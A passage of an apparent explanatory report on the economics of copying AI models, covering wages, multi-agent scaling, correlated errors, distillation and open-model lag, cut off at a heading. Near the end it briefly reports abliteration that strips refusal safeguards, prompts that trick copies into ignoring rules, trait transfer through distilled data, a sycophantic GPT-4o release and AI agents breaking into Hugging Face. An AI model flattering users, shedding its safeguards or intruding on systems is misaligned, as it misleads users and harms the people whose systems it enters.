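There are exceptions. Google has used Hinton's method since 2017 to improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboard. Each phone trains a small model on its owner's typing and sends back only the changes in the weights, which Google's servers average. In 2025 Cursor, which makes programming software, said it was retraining its code-completion model several times a day on whether users had accepted its suggestions. This retraining is fast, but a central program learns from all the users' records, and the model does one narrow task that users judge with a keystroke.

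Broader models are harder to update this way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering, which it attributed partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that learned from one company's files might reveal them to another company's staff. New training can also weaken old skills. Lampinen and colleagues found that models use facts from a prompt more flexibly than facts from fine-tuning. Shared notes avoid most of these problems because people can read them, correct them and restrict who sees them, but the model must process them again in every session.

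Epoch AI raises the possibility that deployed AI workers could pool what they learn, which would let AI systems pick up missing skills very quickly. If 7 million digital workers each worked the equivalent of an eight-hour day, together they would gain about 28,000 years of working experience in a day. Even a learner that needed 10,000 times as much experience as a person would get the equivalent of nearly three years on the job from that day, provided that the work was all of one kind and the copies didn't keep handling the same cases.

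## What many copies produce: economic models and their tests

Economists have models of how much many copies of an AI would produce and what their work would be worth, neither of which can be worked out just from the number of copies a developer can run. Researchers have begun to test the assumptions behind these economic models.

### Non-rival goods

*Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), by the economist Paul Romer, bases a theory of growth on the difference between rival and non-rival goods. A hammer is rival because only one person can use it at a time, while a design is non-rival because any number of factories can follow it at once. Romer counted a person's skill as rival, since the person can be in only one place. The skill in a model's weights can be used in many places at once, though the chips that run them are rival.

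Suppose a factory uses a design A to turn workers, machines and materials, X, into output F(A, X). A second factory with the same inputs doubles the output without anyone having to invent the design again:

F(A, 2X) = 2 · F(A, X)

If the owners double the workers, machines and materials and also improve the design, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Perfect competition would push the price down to the cost of the workers, machines and materials, leaving nothing to pay for the design. Nobody will pay to develop a design unless something, such as a patent, secrecy or a head start, lets them charge more than the marginal cost.

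Cheap duplication also makes the average cost fall as sales grow. If development costs D and each hour of work costs m to run, the average cost of q hours is

D/q + m

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and $5 to run for each hour's worth of programming, a running cost within Epoch AI's range of $1 to $10. The average cost per hour is $55 if the developer sells 100 million hours, $10 if it sells 1 billion and $5.50 if it sells 10 billion. Ten billion hours is a year's work for 5 million full-time employees.

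### Output as a product of training and copies

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had corrected the Chinchilla constants a year earlier, worked out a formula for the "train-once-deploy-many" argument in an article for Epoch AI. They write f(T, I) for the output of a model trained with T operations and run with I. Their first assumption is that twice as much inference compute runs twice as many copies and doubles the output:

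f(T, 2I) = 2 · f(T, I)

They also assume that a developer can save on training by spending more on inference. Dividing the training compute by x leaves output unchanged if the developer multiplies the inference compute by xᶜ:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · xᶜ)

The exponent c is the rate at which training compute trades off against the compute used to run the model. A developer can train a model less and compensate by letting it reason for longer or choosing the best of many attempts. Distilling a large model into a small one takes more training but reduces the compute needed for each answer. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty.

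The second equation holds for any x, so we can set x equal to T:

f(T, I) = f(1, I · Tᶜ)

By the first assumption, the right-hand side is a constant times I · Tᶜ. Output is therefore proportional to I · Tᶜ.

If c is 1, a developer can double its output either by doubling inference compute to run twice as many copies or by doubling training compute. Doing both doubles total compute and quadruples output. If c is 0.5, doing both makes output 2.8 times as large. This is Romer's argument, with the model's weights as the design. Human economies also get increasing returns from research, but they can't copy a trained worker.

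Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the exchange works over only a few orders of magnitude, because beyond some point no amount of inference makes up for missing training. They show that this is enough if training and inference grow together. Suppose c is 1 and the exchange works only while the ratio of training to inference compute is between 0.1 and 10. A developer at a ratio of 10 can run 100 times as many copies, which raises output 100-fold and lowers the ratio to 0.1. It can then get the same output from ten times the training and a tenth of the inference, which brings the ratio back to 10. Training and inference have each grown tenfold, and output has grown 100-fold. (Their published formula for the size of this step has its exponent upside down, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

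The increasing returns must eventually end. Producing a token takes at least about one operation, so the computation per token can't fall forever, and on any given task a model hardly improves beyond some amount of training. The formula also leaves out prices. Four times as much legal advice would probably bring in less than four times the revenue.

Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI workers make the chips that they run on. K is the stock of chips. A fraction q of them train models, and the rest run models that make more chips:

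dK/dt = (1 − q) · K · Tᶜ

dT/dt = q · K

More chips allow more training, which makes every chip more productive, so growth speeds up. In the example, c is 1, half the chips do training, and K and T both start at 1. Solving the equations shows that the stock of chips first doubles after 1.05 units of time, then after another 0.65, then after another 0.43. It becomes infinite 3.14 units after the start. Without further training, every doubling would take 1.39 units.

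No real stock of chips can become infinite, so the model applies at most until something else runs short. It leaves out power stations, raw materials and worn-out chips. It also assumes that output grows in proportion to the number of AI workers, which Erdil and Besiroglu themselves call unrealistic.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) what would happen to wages if employers could copy workers who were computer emulations of human brains. If a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another. The new copies compete with the old ones, and wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running a copy. Thomas Malthus had made a similar argument about population and food, but copies can multiply far faster than people.

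Hanson's argument, applied to Epoch AI's figures, implies that pay for an hour of programming would fall from $50–$100 toward the $1–$10 that the tokens cost. Pay would fall only for the parts of the job that copies do as well as people. The fall could also take a long time, because high demand for copies would make scarce chips more expensive, and chip owners would collect the difference.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds that wages may rise before they fall. While machines do only some jobs, their output makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. Once machines can take over most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices do, even as the economy grows ten or more times faster than before.

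Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a similar result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where wages depend on two opposing effects. Automation replaces people in some tasks, while investment in machines and buildings makes the remaining human work more productive. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may fall sooner if automation outpaces investment. A shortage of land or anything else in fixed supply makes the fall worse.

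In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which an economy needs more of to grow, from accessory work, which it can grow without. In his model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work as computing power expands. People may keep some accessory work, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. That limit could be high for work that takes a lot of computation. Even so, labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not.

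All four economists describe AI that can do most or all human work, so researchers can't use today's wages to test their conclusions. But they can already test whether output grows in proportion to the number of copies.

### Many agents on one job

A thousand copies that each help a different customer do about a thousand times as much work as one, if there are enough customers. Sharing a single job is harder. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If N agents can divide up a fraction F of the work, and coordination reduces their efficiency to E, the job goes faster by a factor of

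1 / ((1 − F) + F/(N · E))

In an illustrative code review, F and E are both 0.8. Two agents finish 1.4 times as fast as one agent with no coordination overhead, four finish 2.2 times as fast, and sixteen finish 3.8 times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed a factor of five, however many agents are used, because a fifth of the work must be done in sequence.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, measured the gains from using up to 128 copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The copies posted their findings to a shared store and searched it as they worked. Each search returned a limited number of messages and favored those that other copies had cited, so no copy had to read everything.

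| Task | 1 agent | 16 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from scattered web documents | 38.1% | 65.3% | – |
| Proving theorems | 24.0% | 56.0% | just under 60% |
| Finding contradictions planted in software manuals | 4.1% | 29.4% | 50.9% |

Scores like these can't keep rising in proportion to the number of copies, because they can't exceed 100%. But the theorem scores leveled off well below 100%, which suggests that the remaining problems were too hard for the model no matter how many copies tried. Searching manuals for contradictions is easier to divide up, and 128 agents found about 12 times as many as one agent did. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, and a larger set of documents, eight agents found more than five times as many as one.

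How agents communicate makes a large difference. Four agents with the shared store answered 55.1% of the web questions, while four that worked separately answered 38.0% and repeated much of each other's searching. In a system where every agent read everything the others wrote, raising the number of agents from two to sixteen increased tokens per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

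Large groups run into this problem because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of members. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and sixteen form 120. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance first rose and then fell. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total with 20 agents than with 10, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency dropped from 99.8% to 73.2%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that even two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

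*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, instructions and compute. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which is easy to divide among agents. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

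These teams had to divide one agent's compute budget among several agents. That is a good test of whether to split a job, but Erdil and Besiroglu assume that doubling the copies also doubles the compute. Qi's experiments are closer to that assumption, and they support it only roughly, for work that is easy to divide. The output of human teams doesn't grow in proportion to their size either, so copies may still have the advantage over an equally large group of people.

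### Copies that make the same mistakes

An employer who has nine people check a contract expects some of them to notice what the others miss. Nine copies of a model may all miss the same clause. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. With independent errors it would have been right about 94% of the time.

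Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. The comparison favors people, though, because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At a correlation of 0.53, even a million judges are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones. Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

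*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models failed the same 17 problems in a mathematics set. These made up 5.2% of the set, more than twice the share that the correlations between the models would predict. A system that picks one of the models' answers cannot solve these problems. Seventeen is a small number, and some of the problems could have errors in the answer key, but Chen found a similar pattern in programming.

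Shared errors don't reduce the number of invoices that a thousand copies of a model can process, but the copies may all misread the same unusual tax rule, whereas a thousand bookkeepers make different mistakes. In a hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent.

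Copies may also have the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer open-ended requests 50 times each. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. For one request, which asked for a metaphor about time, they reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

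Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated that test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, but the rest contained many different comparisons. They also found that Jiang's measure of similarity often gave high scores to answers with different ideas because the answers responded to the same request. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. Neither group asked people for metaphors about time, and many people might have thought of a river too. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so a firm that wants a thousand ideas from a thousand copies should probably vary their instructions.

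### Bottlenecks

Suppose a team spends 100 hours on each new version of an app, 50 writing code and 50 deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users. If AI makes writing the code ten times as fast, a release takes 55 hours, and the team can release 1.8 times as often. Even if writing the code took no time, a release would still take 50 hours, so output could at most double. Adding copies of the coding model could not raise output beyond that unless they could also do some of the other work.

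Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern in data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work by themselves.

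| Measure | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The gains shrank most between lines of code and files changed, and sharply again between pull requests and projects, where people still did the work. Demirer and colleagues matched programmers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checked the method on coding tools without AI, because programmers might adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate the gains.

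Their model of production assumes that people put the same effort as before into later stages. If one stage produces A times as much, the output of the next rises by a factor of

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the later stage depends on what it receives from the earlier one, and σ measures how easily more of that material can replace human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, so the material is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, multiplying the number of commits by 2.8 raises the next stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited number of commits would raise it by only 26%.

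The limit may extend beyond the programmers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several online stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four stores they studied. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have had no more time for apps than before. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, and they don't measure quality directly, so they could miss some of the benefit.

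These findings limit what the train-once-deploy-many model can predict for now, because it predicts accelerating growth only if AI does every stage of making chips. If one stage still depended on a fixed number of people, and σ were as low as in software, output would reach a ceiling however many copies worked on the rest. In software, a tool that helps with the last stage can therefore add more to final output than a much more powerful one that only writes code. Better models could remove such bottlenecks, as Restrepo expects, and agents already do more of the stages than autocomplete did.

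### One seller or several

High fixed costs and low marginal costs can leave an industry with a single seller. Economists call this a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market for less than two firms could:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. In the earlier example, one developer could supply 1 billion hours of programming for $10 an hour. Two developers that each spent $5 billion and split the market would need $15. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has this cost structure. He added that popular products collect more data from users, which makes the products better and attracts still more users.

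In a 2026 *Minnesota Law Review* essay, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib reply that fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They cite estimates of about $1 billion for training GPT-5 and $5 billion for running OpenAI's models, compared with expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. The programming example supports their argument, because if the market grows to 10 billion hours, a second developer raises the average cost by only 50 cents an hour.

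They also argue that competitors can follow cheaply. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, but DeepSeek later trained a better model for about $5 million. They acknowledge that this figure excludes the research behind the model, but others can now use what DeepSeek published. They doubt that user data gives the largest company a lasting advantage, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems they design themselves. Customers also have different preferences, so some will pay for Claude and others for ChatGPT even if one is cheaper.

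The evidence so far favors them, since several companies compete at the frontier and prices have fallen quickly. But the final training run is a small part of what a leading developer spends, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. If development costs grow as fast as the market, it will remain expensive for a second developer to enter. Goldstein and Salib also compare AI to a factory that reaches capacity, after which a new firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the established firm can. The comparison holds for data centers but not for model weights, because an established developer can copy its model into a new data center, while a newcomer has to train its own model or use somebody else's.

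Competition could also push prices too low for companies to pay for new models, which is Romer's pricing problem again. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with revenue of $10 trillion a year and a profit margin of 1%. If that 1% is what remains after the cost of running the models, each company has $100 billion a year to cover both training and profit. Goldstein and Salib accept that a little market power may be useful, because a few months of high profits before competitors catch up reward a company for developing a better model.

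Competition between owners also affects who benefits when copies replace people. In Hanson's argument, wages fall to the cost of running a copy because many owners compete to supply copies. A single owner could charge slightly less than a human programmer and keep most of the savings. Competitors with older models would hold that price down, but only for work those models can do.

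## How fast a capability spreads once one model has it

How long a developer can charge extra for a new capability depends on how soon competitors can offer it too. Human skills usually spread slowly, because each learner needs teaching. Suppose one expert can train ten apprentices in four years, and all eleven then train ten more each. The number of experts grows elevenfold every four years and passes a million in 24 years.

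A skill spreads faster among people who already know most of what it requires. American surgeons began removing gallbladders through keyhole incisions in 1988, and by 1992 they used this method for about 80% of gallbladder removals. But each surgeon had to learn the technique separately, and surgeons injured patients' bile ducts most often in their first few dozen operations. A new copy of a model has no such learning period for anything the original already does well.

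### Hosting, downloading and imitating

Most people use leading models through a hosted service. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and customers send prompts over the internet. When the developer installs a better model, all customers can use it that day and pay only for the tokens they use. The developer keeps the weights, so it can watch for misuse, ban an account or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to. The developer's supply of chips limits how many people it can serve.

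With open weights, the user gets the file itself, and once the developer has published it, it can't stop people from copying it. Amazon published Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, on December 1, 2026. TrustList's *Ergo* lists the smallest version at 626 gigabytes, which would take about 14 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Running it is harder, because the weights alone nearly fill the memory of eight H100s. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon designed the model to run best on its own chips, so it is unclear how easily others can use it at first.

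A competitor can also imitate a hosted model without having its weights, by saving the model's answers to many questions and training another model on them. This is called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates these at around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in all. At the $30 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5, that much output would cost $120,000. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that output once would take about 530 GPU-hours, or $1,300 at $2.50 an hour.

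These sums leave out most of what the student model cost, because distillation adds skills cheaply to a model that somebody has already trained at great expense. DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many as the distillation used.

The student also has to be large enough. The table gives scores on AIME (a competition for strong high-school mathematicians), MATH (mostly easier problems) and GPQA (doctoral-level science questions).

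| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student based on Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

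The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of its teacher's score on AIME. Someone who tested it only on MATH, which has easier problems, would greatly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability it had acquired.

The owner of a hosted model can try to stop distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or by offering its best model only to selected customers. Blocking is difficult because accounts used for distillation can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. Anthropic objects to the fraud and the breach of its terms, but describes distillation itself as a legitimate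 method that developers routinely use on their own models. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) reported that more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents described increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. Reuters noted that this could weaken American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, since developers there can build on what their rivals have already paid for.

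### How far behind open models are

Patel's claim that laggards catch up quickly is based on measurements of how far open models trail closed ones. The usual method is to take a new open model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. Using this method, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind.

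Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of many tests, the figure Patel cites. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of three months and some later ones for particular skills. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have also tested open models. AISI reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI published a second evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in July.

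| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
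| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI picked its tests before seeing any results and included some private ones. On this set, V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 tests, with open models lagging by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and questions from those tests can leak into the training data, so the longer estimates are probably closer to what a user would notice.

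It isn't clear that the lag between closed and open models is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, but Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag in May corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Past lags don't predict future ones, either. AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

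Ergo shows how much the answer can vary for a single model. Amazon (2026) compared it with other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and with closed ones. Two of the tests below are public, and the other two use work from Amazon's own businesses that the company kept out of Ergo's training data.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
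| DeepSWE, public programming tasks | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| Amazon's programming tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |

On DeepSWE, both open models beat Opus 5.5 and Astra, so that test shows no lag. On Amazon's longest tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded about three times as often as Amazon's Ergo, even though tasks from Amazon's own businesses might be expected to suit Ergo. Ergo beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, on all four tests. On most of these tests, Ergo therefore falls between the closed models of spring and autumn 2026.

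Few people own a machine that can run a model of Ergo's size. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, has 32 gigabytes of memory, and it would take twenty of them to hold even the smallest version of Ergo. People with a gaming computer have to use much smaller models, many of which got part of their ability from distillation. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

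### Why followers catch up

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that followers catch up quickly because they can copy data through distillation. Epoch AI compares distillation with other ways for a company with a tenth of a leader's computing budget to keep up. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Distillation does, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Followers gain no such advantage from inventing better algorithms, since leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Its evidence is patchy, and distillation saves much more compute for a narrow skill than for general ability.

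This only partly supports Patel's account of how followers catch up. A follower that needs a third as much computation still has to close the rest of a tenfold gap some other way. Distillation also doesn't teach a model everything it needs for long tasks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, points out that reasoning in many different settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. That may be why Ergo and Kimi do so much worse on Amazon's longest tasks than on DeepSWE, though Amazon's results can't establish the cause.

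Training methods spread too, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. In 2021 a small academic team built a program for predicting the shapes of proteins within seven months of learning what DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could do. The team knew the general design but few details, and its program scored 80.3, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Leaders can copy their followers' methods too. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more computation for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from others.

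Another explanation is that any given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. If it falls r-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the compute can match the leader's model after

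12 · ln(10) / ln(r) months

This gives ten months if the compute needed falls 16-fold a year and seven months if it falls 60-fold. These figures are close to the longer lags in the table, even without a separate allowance for distillation. At the older estimate of a threefold fall each year, it would take 25 months. But MIRI's estimate is based on the models that reached each level with the least compute, and some of those probably learned from stronger models' output, so it may already include the effect Patel describes.

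Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT quoted in Fast Company Middle East, gives a different reason. Much of the recent progress has come from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, all of which companies can add to an existing model. Another company can copy such an improvement without repeating all of pretraining.

All of these explanations predict that followers will catch up within months, so a short lag alone can't show which is right. A more informative test would compare how long followers take to match models that anyone can query with how long they take to match models that only a few customers can query. Restricting access should lengthen the lag considerably if Patel is right, but make little difference if followers catch up mainly because of cheaper computation and published methods.

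### Will the gap close?

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that spending more on training will eventually buy very little advantage. A research brief, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), explains their calculation. Two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000, which one multiplies by 3.6 every year and the other never changes. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms, both train on the same kind of data, and their losses follow a scaling law like Chinchilla's.

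If a dollar's worth of training becomes G times as effective each year, the difference between their losses after t years is

K · [G^(−st) − (3.6 · G)^(−st)]

K is the part of the loss that both developers could remove at the start, and s measures how quickly extra compute reduces it. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, s is about 0.18. The difference starts at zero and grows as the richer developer pulls ahead. It eventually shrinks because both terms approach zero as the models near the irreducible loss E. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, reports that the difference peaked after roughly five years in the MIT simulation. The timing of the peak is sensitive to the inputs. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, G is 4, and the formula gives a peak after about three years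 and a fall to a third of that maximum by year ten.

Under the same equations, however, the developer with $1,000 takes 9.6 years to reach the loss that the richer developer reaches in five, and 19 years to reach the loss that the richer one reaches in ten. The lag in time keeps growing even while the difference in loss disappears. A stable lag of four months between open and closed models therefore doesn't support or contradict the MIT argument.

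The calculation also assumes that better algorithms reach everyone at once. If leaders kept their methods secret, this would be part of what it had to show. The calculation may not apply to models that learn from synthetic data or from their own attempts, as the best ones now do, because these models aren't limited to predicting human text. A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that being slightly better may be enough to win a contest, such as a game or a cyberattack. Their argument is more convincing for tasks with a natural ceiling, such as filling in a tax return, where a more expensive model has no advantage once a cheaper one can do the task correctly.

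### Withdrawing a model, or failing to

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Anthropic could comply because the models ran on servers it controlled. Customers still had the answers they had saved, so even a complete withdrawal would not have stopped someone from training on them.

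Nobody can do the same with weights that have left the developer's control. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights, but people kept copying them. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could copy them just as easily.

The owner of a copy can also remove its safeguards. CAISI mentions abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses the pattern inside a model associated with refusing a request. Often this isn't necessary. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests for hacking help but never refused to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, when the task did not mention a malicious purpose. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.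 On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risks reportedly does not yet cover open models. Governments can still regulate the data centers needed to run a very large model for many users, but that does little to stop a small group with a few rented servers.

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. If open models reach a closed model's hacking ability after four to seven months, defenders who can use the closed model have that long to find and fix weaknesses. The MIT researchers similarly advise regulators to work out safety rules while only a few large companies have the most capable models. They also think limits on chip sales will not be enough in the long run, and that governments may have to regulate data and algorithms.

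The same permanence is one of the main reasons to want open weights. A hospital or small firm that builds its work around an open model can't lose access because a supplier raises prices or a government intervenes, the way Anthropic's customers did for nineteen days in June. It can run the model on its own machines without sending records to anyone, adapt it to its needs and pay only for the computing. Some kinds of safety research also require the weights. Openness can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers can change their methods within a week and a hospital can't.

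Most of these benefits would remain if developers withheld only models with dangerous abilities, or delayed publishing them until defenders had had time to prepare. In the meantime, defenders without access to those models would be worse off.

### Copied flaws

Copies share security weaknesses as well as mistakes. A prompt that tricks one copy into ignoring its rules will usually work on every other copy, whereas a trick that fools one employee may not fool another. In a hosted service, the developer can correct the fault for everyone on the same day. With open weights, each user has to learn about the corrected version and install it, which some will never do.

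Distillation can also pass on weaknesses. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named owls as its favorite animal much more often after this training, though nothing in the lists referred to them. This worked only when both models had started from the same or very similar weights, so the risk is greater when a company distills its own models than when a competitor distills them. But ordinary mistakes in a model's answers can pass to any model trained on those answers.

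### From availability to use

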